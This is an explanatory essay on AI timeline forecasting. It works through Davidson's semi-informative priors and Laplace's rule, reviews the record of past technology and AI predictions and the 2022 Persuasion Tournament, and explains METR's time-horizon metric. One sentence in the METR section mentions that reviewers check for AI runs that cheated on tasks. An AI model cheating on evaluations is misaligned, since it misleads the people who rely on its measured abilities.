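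Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year this person learns how many researchers are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and that they haven't yet built human-level AI, but not what any AI system can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to human-level AI arriving by the end of 2036. He chose that year because Holden Karnofsky had written in 2016 that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Davidson's answer was about 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

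### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His solution works for an unbroken run of failures too. Suppose that each year of AI research has the same chance p of success, and that nobody knows p. Laplace treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives:

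∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

By the same formula, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1 ÷ (n + 2). Dividing this by the chance of n failures in a row, 1 ÷ (n + 1), gives the chance of another failure next year after n years of failure, which is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The chance of success next year is therefore 1 ÷ (n + 2). Zabell (1989) gives the general form of the rule, in which the chance of success on the next trial after r successes in m trials is (r + 1) ÷ (m + 2).

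By the end of 2020, researchers had failed for 64 years, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021. To get the chance that all of the next 16 years fail, we multiply the yearly chances of failure:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

The chance of success by the end of 2036 is therefore 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

The rule gives implausibly high probabilities when we apply it in 1956, before any failures: a 50% chance of human-level AI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson doubted that even the very optimistic participants in the Dartmouth workshop, where the field began, would have given probabilities that high. His later essay, *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, gives two more examples. Applied when a second country had just acquired nuclear weapons, the rule would have put the chance of a nuclear war during 1950 at one in two. It would also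 have given even odds that the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, would fall down within a year of opening.

People in 1956 already knew that ambitious research rarely succeeds in a year, but Laplace's rule leaves this knowledge out. The 64 failures lower the estimate from 1/2 to 1/66, but Davidson argued that it is still too high in 2020 because it started much too high.

### The choice of a time unit

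The probability from Laplace's rule also depends on the length of each trial, even if nothing about AI research changes. With trials of two years instead of one, the chance of human-level AI in the first ten years is 83%, and with trials of one month it is 99%.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a region for ten years. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit. If an event hasn't happened in T years, the chance that it also doesn't happen in the next t years is:

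1 ÷ (1 + t/T)

For AI in 2020, T is 64 and t is 16, so the chance of continued failure is 80% and the chance of success is again 20%. The choice of unit hardly matters by then, because 64 trials already bring Laplace's rule close to its limit.

The new formula no longer depends on the choice of units, but its estimates are still optimistic. After one year of failure, it gives a 50% chance of success in the following year. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does poorly when people have good reason to expect a long wait and have only watched for a short time. They consider Davidson's method better when relevant past cases are available, and offer theirs as a quick rule of thumb.

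### Davidson's repair

Davidson turned the fixed assumptions in Laplace's rule into four inputs that a forecaster can choose:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first trial, before anybody has failed. Laplace's rule makes it 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how strongly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule uses one.
- The start date determines when to begin counting failures.
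- The definition of a trial can be a year, or some amount of research or computation.

The term "virtual success" comes from another way to read Laplace's rule. The rule gives the same probability as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials, then calculating the share of all trials that succeeded. Davidson kept the one imaginary success but added more imaginary failures. With one success and 299 failures, the probability that the first real trial succeeds is 1/300.

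If the first-trial probability is 1/m and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is:

1 ÷ (m + n/v)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years then pass without success. The yearly chance falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson thought that 50 failures should leave the chance below 1/105 but well above 1/600, so he preferred between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. Sevilla and Erdil would have liked a more rigorous argument for this choice, but the choice makes little difference to his central case.

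In that case, Davidson used a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success, a start date of 1956 and trials of one year. After 64 failures, the yearly chance is 1 ÷ (300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance that the next 16 years all fail is:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

The chance of human-level AI by 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

The 64 failures have lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. Davidson used this to answer the argument that human-level AI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long. In his framework, an estimate well below 5% has to come mostly from assuming, before counting any failures, that the problem is extremely hard.

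The start date matters less than we might expect. Counting from 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy about as much computing power as a brain has, raises the central result to 4.8%. Counting from 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols, lowers it to 2.3%. One could also count from 5000 BC, arguing that people have tried to automate their work since then, but this lowers the result to 0.2% only if an ancient year counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years before 1956 came to between 139 and 220 trials, and the result was about 3%.

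The first-trial probability matters much more. At 1/1000 the chance by 2036 is 1.5%, and at 1/100 it is 8.9%.

### Where the first-trial probability came from

Davidson chose the range from 1/1000 to 1/100 by comparing human-level AI with four reference classes, or groups of past cases:

| Reference class | What Davidson assumed | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 25% succeed within 100 years | About 1/300 |
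| Transformative technologies that people were trying to build in 2020 | Ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in a decade | Below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two so far, with the chance each year proportional to technological progress | Below 1/130 |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | The rate that AI Impacts found | About 1/170 |

Davidson trusted the comparison with ambitious technologies most. He listed 11 large scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years. Because that list contains only successes, he lowered the rate to allow for projects that failed. The comparison with mathematical conjectures had the best data, but he trusted it least because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building human-level AI.

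Davidson considered all four arguments weak and wrote that readers could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Estimates can differ by more than that even within one reference class. For ambitious technologies, he gave an optimistic estimate of 1/50, which assumes that half succeed within 50 years, and a lower limit of 1/3000. These give chances of 12% and 0.5% by 2036. Nobody has counted the failed projects in this class, and the difference comes almost entirely from how many a forecaster assumes there were alongside the 11 successes.

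His reviewers proposed other classes. One was the time between the first idea for a technology and its arrival, such as the wait for flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Another was very old ambitions like immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. A forecaster who puts human-level AI among these will expect a much longer wait than one who compares it with the successes of modern engineering. To choose between the classes, a forecaster has to judge how hard the problem is. Davidson avoided estimating the missing know-how directly, but his first-trial probability is still an estimate of it.

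In the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson's short summary, a reader suspected him of counting the failures twice. The reader argued that we know human-level AI is "highly ambitious" partly because researchers have failed to build it for 65 years. If that knowledge lowers the first-trial probability, the same failures shouldn't lower the estimate again. Davidson answered that it would have been fair to call the goal highly ambitious in 1956, since everybody could see that such a system would automate nearly all labor. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have made his range too low.

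The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify Laplace's rule. A forecaster in 1956 without hindsight might have chosen 1/50 or even 1/20, but would have needed a strange view of research to choose the rule's 1/2.

### Counting researchers and computation

AI research grew from a few people in 1960 to many thousands in 2020, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He used percentages because he was unsure how many orders of magnitude of effort the problem needs. If every researcher-year had the same chance of success, the field's rapid growth would put most of the probability in a period of about 20 years, which he thought was much too confident.

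He reasoned that if AI research grew at a typical pace, counting researchers should give the same answer as counting years. For the typical pace he took 4.3% a year, the average growth in the number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. AI research appeared to be growing by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers. At that pace each calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a typical year. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159 and the next 16 as about 40, which gives:

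1 − (299 + 159) ÷ (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

For his remaining definition, Davidson counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. He started from GPT-3, which had cost about $4.6 million to train. He assumed that computation would become 100 times cheaper by 2036, and that a developer would by then spend either $100 million or $100 billion on the largest training run. These assumptions imply that the largest amount of computation would grow by 3.3 or 6.3 orders of magnitude.

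Davidson then needed a chance of success for each increase. In one version, he assumed that doubling the total amount of research is worth about five doublings of computation. He based this on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which better algorithms halved the computation needed about 5.5 times over seven years, while the total amount of research roughly doubled. The chance of human-level AI by 2036 was 7% with the lower spending and about 13% with the higher.

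Other versions used the brain and evolution, as Cotra had. In one, human-level AI needs at least 10²¹ FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks while its developers look for faults. Cotra estimated that evolution used 10⁴¹ FLOP, 20 orders of magnitude more. Davidson set aside a 20% chance that even evolution's total would not be enough and divided the other 80% equally among those 20 orders of magnitude, giving each 4%. Developers had already passed 2.7 of them without success, which raised the chance for each of the rest to about 4.5%. The chance of human-level AI by 2036 is then 15% if compute grows by 3.3 orders of magnitude and 28% if it grows by 6.3.

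Averaging across the versions gave 15%, almost four times the result from counting years. Davidson admitted that the biological versions departed from the spirit of his report. They rely on hardware forecasts and estimates of how much computation human-level AI requires, both of which a base rate was supposed to make unnecessary. They also make Davidson's result only partly independent support for Cotra's, since he took his computing prices, his higher spending figure and his estimate of evolution's total computation from her draft.

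| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 25% |
| All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

To combine the estimates, Davidson gave each definition an initial weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that human-level AI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights for the failures up to 2020, which lowered the weight of any version that had implied success was likely by then. The same method gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. In Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, the combined forecast reaches 10% around 2044 and doesn't reach 50% this century.

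### The constant chance per trial

Davidson's basic model gives every trial the same unknown chance of success. A reader of his essay on Laplace's rule objected that technology improves, so success should be more likely in later years. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* thought it made no sense to speak of a first trial and called the whole estimate "useless".

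Before any research has begun, the model makes 1957 the most likely single year for human-level AI to arrive, although nobody could have built it then. Davidson agreed that this was unrealistic and tried models in which human-level AI requires several separate achievements. In those models, the chance of finishing all of them in a given year is tiny at first, rises for some decades and then slowly declines.

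To compare the models, Davidson kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same in each. The chance of human-level AI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred, because the new models moved probability from the early years, when success was very unlikely, to later ones. When the achievements had to come in a fixed order, the yearly chance after 50 years was still within a factor of two of the simple model's.

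So the constant chance does less harm than it seems to, but only because Davidson assumed that nobody knows how many achievements are still missing. In an appendix he calculated the chances if people do know, assuming that each missing achievement is independent of the others, has not been reached in 64 years of effort and started with Laplace's generous chance of 50%. The chance of finishing by 2036 is 20% if one achievement is missing, 4% if two are and 0.8% if three are. Knowing that three achievements remained instead of one would change the forecast more than any choice of model. Hanson had asked Moravec for much the same number, how many discoveries were still to be made, but Moravec didn't have it either.

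### If human-level AI is impossible

All of these models imply that human-level AI will arrive eventually if the effort keeps growing. A forecaster can instead start with some probability that it is impossible and raise that probability as failures accumulate. Davidson tried a starting value of 20%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability of impossibility rises to 23% by 2020, and including it lowers the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%.

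The effect is much larger for optimistic forecasters. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, success before 2020 would have been very likely, so its absence raises the weight on impossibility to 67%, which cuts the chance by 2036 from 18% to 5.9%. With Laplace's 1/2, the weight passes 90% and the chance by 2036 drops below 2%, less than a third of what a forecaster gets by starting at 1/100. A forecaster who was more optimistic in 1956 can therefore end up more pessimistic in 2020. Davidson took this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20, since human brains already do what human-level AI would have to do, and 64 years without success don't seem like good evidence that it is impossible.

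### Six more years without success

Nobody built human-level AI between 2021 and 2026. If we count those years as six more failures, the yearly chance in Davidson's central case falls from 1/364 to 1/370. Only ten years remain until the end of 2036, so the chance of human-level AI by then falls from 4.2% to 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%. Under Sevilla and Erdil's rule, it falls from 20% to 12.5%.

Davidson's calculation would have given the same result if AI hadn't improved at all, but in the same six years AI went from GPT-3 to a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance.

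Counting computation reflects a little more of what has happened. If the computation in the largest training runs has grown by 3.6 times a year since GPT-3, as Alexander's figures indicate, it has grown by about 3.6 orders of magnitude in total, already more than the 3.3 in Davidson's lower scenario for 2036. In the version that divides the probability equally, this growth carried a 16% chance of human-level AI by now, and each further order of magnitude carries about a 5% chance. But this version also ignores what the resulting models can do, because it includes only the size of the training runs.

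Davidson had made this limitation clear, calling his result a starting point that people should update with other evidence. He thought the chance for the next few years should be lower because AI in 2021 was nowhere near people at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. He also noted that surveys of AI researchers and Cotra's forecast pointed to higher chances over the following decades. He calculated that, without this other evidence, his overall estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

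To update the 4.6% on the progress of 2021 to 2026, a forecaster estimates how much more likely that progress was if human-level AI will arrive by 2036 than if it won't, then multiplies the odds, about 1 to 21, by that ratio. A ratio of 10 raises the chance to about 33%, and a ratio of 100 raises it to about 83%. To choose a ratio, the forecaster has to judge how close AI has come to human abilities and how fast it is improving, and Davidson designed his method to avoid relying on those judgments.

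## How well forecasts of new technology have done

Forecasters using Davidson's method must judge AI's progress for themselves. People have made similar judgments about many technologies, and the accuracy of those forecasts can serve as a base rate for how much to trust a predicted date.

### Powered flight

In the summer of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a new glider in North Carolina, with disappointing results. On the way home, according to the history *Wright Brothers National Memorial, North Carolina*, Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly within a thousand years. He later reduced this to 50 years. The brothers flew on December 17, 1903, a little over two years after the remark.

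Most people know the story from Wilbur Wright's later confession that he had said "man would not fly for fifty years". Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* dates the confession to 1908. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)* includes another sentence, in which he says he has avoided all predictions since, but it gives no source. The exact wording is therefore uncertain, though the accounts all give fifty years.

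Wilbur Wright knew more about flight than almost anyone, and the performance of the 1901 glider had made him pessimistic. He and his brother had curved its wings to fit the standard tables of air pressure, compiled by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, but the wings worked worse than the flatter ones of the year before. The brothers concluded that they couldn't rely on the published data, and they considered giving up.

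The Wright brothers replaced the data in about two months at the end of 1901 by testing more than 200 wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel. In 1902 they worked out how to control a glider in every direction, and in 1903 they added an engine and propellers. Wilbur had judged how much time remained by the obstacle in front of him, which is much the same mistake Robert Hyatt later made in computer chess.

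Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that a forecaster in the late 1800s could have used the progress of engines to predict roughly when the airplane would be invented. The forecaster would have compared the power-to-weight ratio of engines with that of bird muscle, and expected a flying machine within a few years of the two becoming equal. Kokotajlo suspected this before his research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for historical engines, which matched bird muscle at about the time of the first flight. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the airplane, but not the decade in which it was invented. He adds that better engines reduce the insight required, because an engine with a hundred times the power for its weight could lift a very crude design.

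The Wrights thought knowledge had mattered more than engine power. In his 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur said people could already build good enough wings and light enough engines, and that the remaining problem was the "inability to balance and steer". *Wilbur Wright (in France)* (2017) summarizes a December 1905 letter in which the brothers denied that a lack of light engines had held flight back. They claimed that engines designed fifty years earlier would have worked in a well-designed airplane. In *Wrights Respond*, a 1906 statement, they wrote that their best results had come from "seeking more knowledge rather than more power".

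The brothers were negotiating to sell their airplane when they wrote the letter, so they had a reason to stress what only they knew. Figures for their first airplane suggest that the engine mattered too. They had planned for an 8-horsepower engine to drive a machine of about 625 pounds, or 78 pounds per horsepower. No manufacturer they wrote to could supply a light enough engine, so they built their own, which produced about 12 horsepower. Including a pilot of about 145 pounds, the finished machine weighed 750 pounds, or 62 pounds per horsepower.

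The engine and its accessories weighed about 200 pounds. If they had weighed twice as much, the load would have been 79 pounds per horsepower, just over what the Wright brothers had planned for. The propellers were just as important. They delivered about a third more useful power than those of earlier builders such as Hiram Maxim and Samuel Langley. With propellers like Maxim's, the same engine could have carried only about 59 pounds per horsepower, and the machine would probably have stayed on the ground.

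This calculation is rough, but it shows how the hardware requirement depends on know-how. In January 1906 the brothers wrote that they could double the weight of their engine without difficulty, partly because they had learned more and partly because the engine had become more powerful.

Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence and would like to know whether it was typical. He also warns that his data are incomplete and that many early figures give the weight of a whole locomotive instead of the engine alone. A forecaster in 1890 would have had to choose the right measure without knowing the outcome. In computer chess, the same kind of reasoning would have given a date at least eight years too early.

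For AI, Kokotajlo's equivalent of bird muscle is a neural network as large as the human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. Erdil estimates that training GPT-4 already took more computation than a brain performs by the age of 30, but human-level AI had not followed by late 2026. This doesn't refute Kokotajlo, because his milestone also requires a brain-sized network and he deliberately left open how to measure size.

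People remember Wilbur Wright's remark because it was so wrong. *Business Jet Traveler* lists it with a 1903 *New York Times* editorial that predicted a flying machine would take one million to 10 million years to develop. Lists of bad predictions can't show how often forecasters are wrong, because the people who compile them leave out the accurate ones.

### Ninety-five predictions about AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a more systematic collection of predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had searched literature dating back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

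Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave one. He left dates unchanged when forecasters had predicted AI somewhat weaker or stronger than a person.

Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions by experts and 33 by other people of when AI would match human abilities. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but many were about the same distance from the year the forecaster made them. Twenty-one of the experts' dates (34%) and 13 of the others (39%) were 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

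The comparison between experts and others turned out to be unreliable. AI Impacts later reported, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, that the comparison came from misreading the spreadsheet. The mistake doesn't affect the combined results, in which 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36%, were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead.

One popular explanation for this cluster is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant, but the researcher will have retired before the forecast can be proved wrong. In a 2016 report for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser suggested a less self-serving reason. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may feel that less than ten years is too soon without a clear path to it, and that more than fifty is overconfident. He also noticed that in a larger collection of forecasts, the median date had moved later by about one year per calendar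 year. If a forecast date always stays the same distance away, it is little help in estimating when the technology will arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the suspicion looks wrong.

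A bigger problem is that the forecasters selected themselves. MIRI pointed out that people who think AI is close are more likely to publish a date. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in the larger collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collection therefore contains fewer independent opinions than forecasts. The failed predictions are an even more selective group, because only predictions with early dates could have been proved wrong by 2012.

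There are also general reasons to expect poor forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades to learn whether they were right, and will get only one such result.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between progress by "grind" (a lot of work and money) and progress that needs new insight. Managers can estimate grind fairly well, even for creative projects such as video games. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought its age suggested that a proof was not close. The proof came 14 years later. They criticize hardware forecasts for treating AI as a matter of grind without showing that it needs no further insights. The NanoGPT speedrun suggests that grind also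 produces some know-how, but the Transformer is hard to describe as a product of grind.

### Surveys of experts

Surveys reduce self-selection because the researcher chooses whom to ask. In the earliest one, published in 1973, Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists, all working in or near AI, when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Almost all expected it to take more than twenty years, and the most common answer was more than fifty.

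The people who answered "more than fifty years" were right, since human-level AI had not arrived by 2023. Their caution also contradicts the common belief that AI researchers have always promised success within a few years. Muehlhauser read histories of the field and found that such optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. But their answer was easy to get right, because it covers any date after 2023, however distant.

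Muehlhauser thought most later surveys had the wrong respondents, such as attendees of a conference for enthusiasts. He made an exception for a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. They asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

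| Chance of human-level AI | Median answer | Mean answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The means are much later than the medians because a few scientists gave very distant dates. Such a survey is also hard to score. The median scientist gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, so the fact that it did not arrive does not show that the forecast was wrong. Until human-level AI arrives, almost any date far enough in the future is compatible with the evidence.

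The survey's median of 2050 was close to many hardware forecasts, but Muehlhauser warned against treating this as confirmation, because the scientists may have had Moravec's and Kurzweil's widely known forecasts in mind when they answered. Muehlhauser had also noticed in conversation that when he persuaded people to change part of their reasoning about AI, they rarely changed their date. He suspected that the reasons they had discussed had not produced the date, and that the same might be true of his own forecasts.

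His own 70% range, given in 2016, ran from 10 to 120 years, or from 2026 to 2136. He also predicted confidently that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years, and he was right. He based this lower limit partly on a list of abilities that AI still lacked and a guess at the shortest time in which researchers could supply them. He admitted that he and everyone else he knew of who used this method guessed mostly by instinct.

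### How errors grow with distance

Researchers can score forecasts much more reliably when the technology has already arrived. Muehlhauser considered a 2012 study by Carie Mullins the most thorough review of past technology forecasts he had seen. By his account, extending a measured trend usually produced more accurate forecasts than expert judgment or any other method. MIRI cites a similar finding from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected pundits' predictions about politics over many years and found that simply extending trends was hard to beat. David Levy's two chess forecasts fit this pattern, since the date from his graph was much closer to the actual date than the one he gave in his own survey.

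Expert judgment can also be wrong in the same direction for a long time. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) mentions that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were about three times too low for several decades. To find out how far a forecaster can trust a trend instead, Farmer and Lafond collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. These ranged from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and beer.

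In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. With the more familiar method of drawing a straight line through the data, forecasters would expect the price to return to the line.

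To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond calculated the average yearly change over the past m years and assumed that it would continue for τ more years. If K is the typical size of a shock, the expected squared error is:

K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from new shocks, which add up over time even if the forecaster knows the average rate. The τ²/m comes from getting the average rate wrong, which matters more for longer forecasts and less when the past record is longer. With five years of data, the second source of error is larger than the first for any forecast more than five years ahead.

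Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from each year in the data, using only the five previous yearly changes. Across the 6,391 forecasts, errors grew the further ahead the forecast was, much as the formula predicted. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a shock in one year tended to carry over into the next. A version of the formula that allows for this carryover fitted the data well. Beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast.

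Solar panel prices fell by about 10% a year over 33 years. A forecast based on those yearly changes gave a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

We can also use the corrected formula to estimate errors in dates. Dividing the error in the logarithm of the price by the logarithm's average yearly change gives how many years early or late a forecaster would expect the price to reach a given level. The table uses all the data for each technology and a forecast 20 years ahead, and takes one standard deviation as the typical error.

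| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Typical error in price | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | A factor of 6 | 4 years |
| Computer memory | 36% | A factor of 18 | 6 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | A factor of 3 | 12 years |

Forecasts of chip prices have larger errors than forecasts of solar prices, but they predict dates more accurately, because chip prices fall so quickly that even a large price error amounts to only a few years of progress. This helps explain how Moravec could predict the arrival of cheap hardware so well from such a rough graph.

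Forecasts for a new technology would probably have larger errors than these. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They had the whole record, but a forecaster at the beginning would not have known which technologies to leave out.

The method also suits hardware much better than know-how. It needs a long record of one quantity, measured in units whose meaning stays the same. Farmer and Lafond had trouble meeting this requirement even for television sets, which became better as well as cheaper, and they limited their study to unit costs. Researchers measuring algorithmic progress still disagree about the average rate, so they can't reliably estimate the size of the shocks around it.

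The shocks may also differ in kind. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of extreme shocks in their cost data, whereas the switch to Transformers may account for most of language models' gain in efficiency. A forecaster who had estimated K from the years before 2017 would have considered such a jump nearly impossible.

Even a perfect record of progress would not show how much computing power is needed to match the brain. At the rate at which transistors became cheaper, it would take about 18 years to get from the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power to the high end. The typical error from the price forecast is only four years in either direction, so better price data would not help much.

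### The Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted threats to humanity and related trends. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Participants worked in teams, exchanged arguments and could revise their answers.

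Several XPT questions resembled the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model but kept Cotra's estimates of the computation required.

| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 |
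| Time for that cost to double | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance of enough computation for transformative AI by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 |

The comparison is imperfect because only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question, and the questions differed from Cotra's. For example, the tournament asked about retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

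The superforecasters did worst on spending. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate had already passed that figure. Many started from current costs, which they thought had been steady at around $10 million for several years, and applied a modest multiplier. They also noted that technology companies were cutting costs. The forecasters who gave higher figures instead considered how much the companies could afford and what governments had spent on past megaprojects.

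The superforecasters were even further off on how quickly spending would grow. Epoch AI's figures for the growth of training runs and the price of computation imply that spending grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year, which means it doubles about every seven months. The superforecasters' forecast implied a doubling time of 8.4 years. Cotra's forecast was also much too slow, but it was closer, even though she made it two years earlier.

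Both price forecasts had proved too pessimistic by 2023, and the superforecasters' was further off. Some superforecasters had used old data without realizing it, and so predicted that computation would cost more in the future than it already cost.

The tournament's forecasters came closer on algorithms. They predicted how much more efficient training on ImageNet would be in 2024 and 2030 than it was with AlexNet. Their median forecasts imply that the compute needed would halve every 1.6 years, an efficiency gain of about 1.5 times a year. Those who expected faster progress mostly extended the past trend. Those who expected slower progress argued that very high growth rates rarely last, that researchers now cared more about building large models than efficient ones, or that people might stop trying to improve ImageNet training.

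The superforecasters' rate was faster than Cotra's but only about half as fast as the halving every nine months that Epoch AI estimated from past data in December 2022. When Hadshar slowed their rate to a halving about every 2.7 years, to match the adjustment Cotra had made to hers, the model's results hardly changed. Most of the forty-year difference between their date and Cotra's came from their forecasts of spending and prices. They went wrong mainly on hardware, supposedly the predictable part of the problem, because they misjudged how much companies would pay for it.

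With the superforecasters' own inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Their direct answers were lower. They gave a 13% chance that cheap AI systems would be able to fully replace human labor, or transform the economy to a similar degree, by 2070. They gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by then, which is a common definition of transformative AI.

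Some of the superforecasters' answers also contradicted each other. When asked separately about growth above 15% by 2100, they gave a 3% chance, which was lower than their figure for 2070, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts were even less consistent, giving 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. About 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of human-level AI by 2070 at half or more, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

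Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually resolve within months or a few years, which let them learn from their mistakes. The contradictions in their forecasts suggest that many of them had no settled view about 2070, so their short-term record is a weak reason to trust their long-term dates.

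## METR's time-horizon trend

David Levy's chess graph tracked what programs could do, so it included progress in know-how without anyone having to measure it. METR proposed a similar scale for AI systems that do software and research work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and others, 2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. (Cotra's effective horizon was something else, the experience a model needs for each training example.)

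### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds and the hardest about 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
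2. The AI system tries each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check for runs in which the system cheated.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has two adjustable numbers, the horizon h and a steepness b. For a task that takes people a time t, the chance of success is:

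1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

The 2025 paper found that systems reached 80% success only on tasks about one-fifth as long as their 50% horizon, which makes b about 0.86. A system with a ten-hour horizon would then have an 80% chance of success on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a fifty-hour one.

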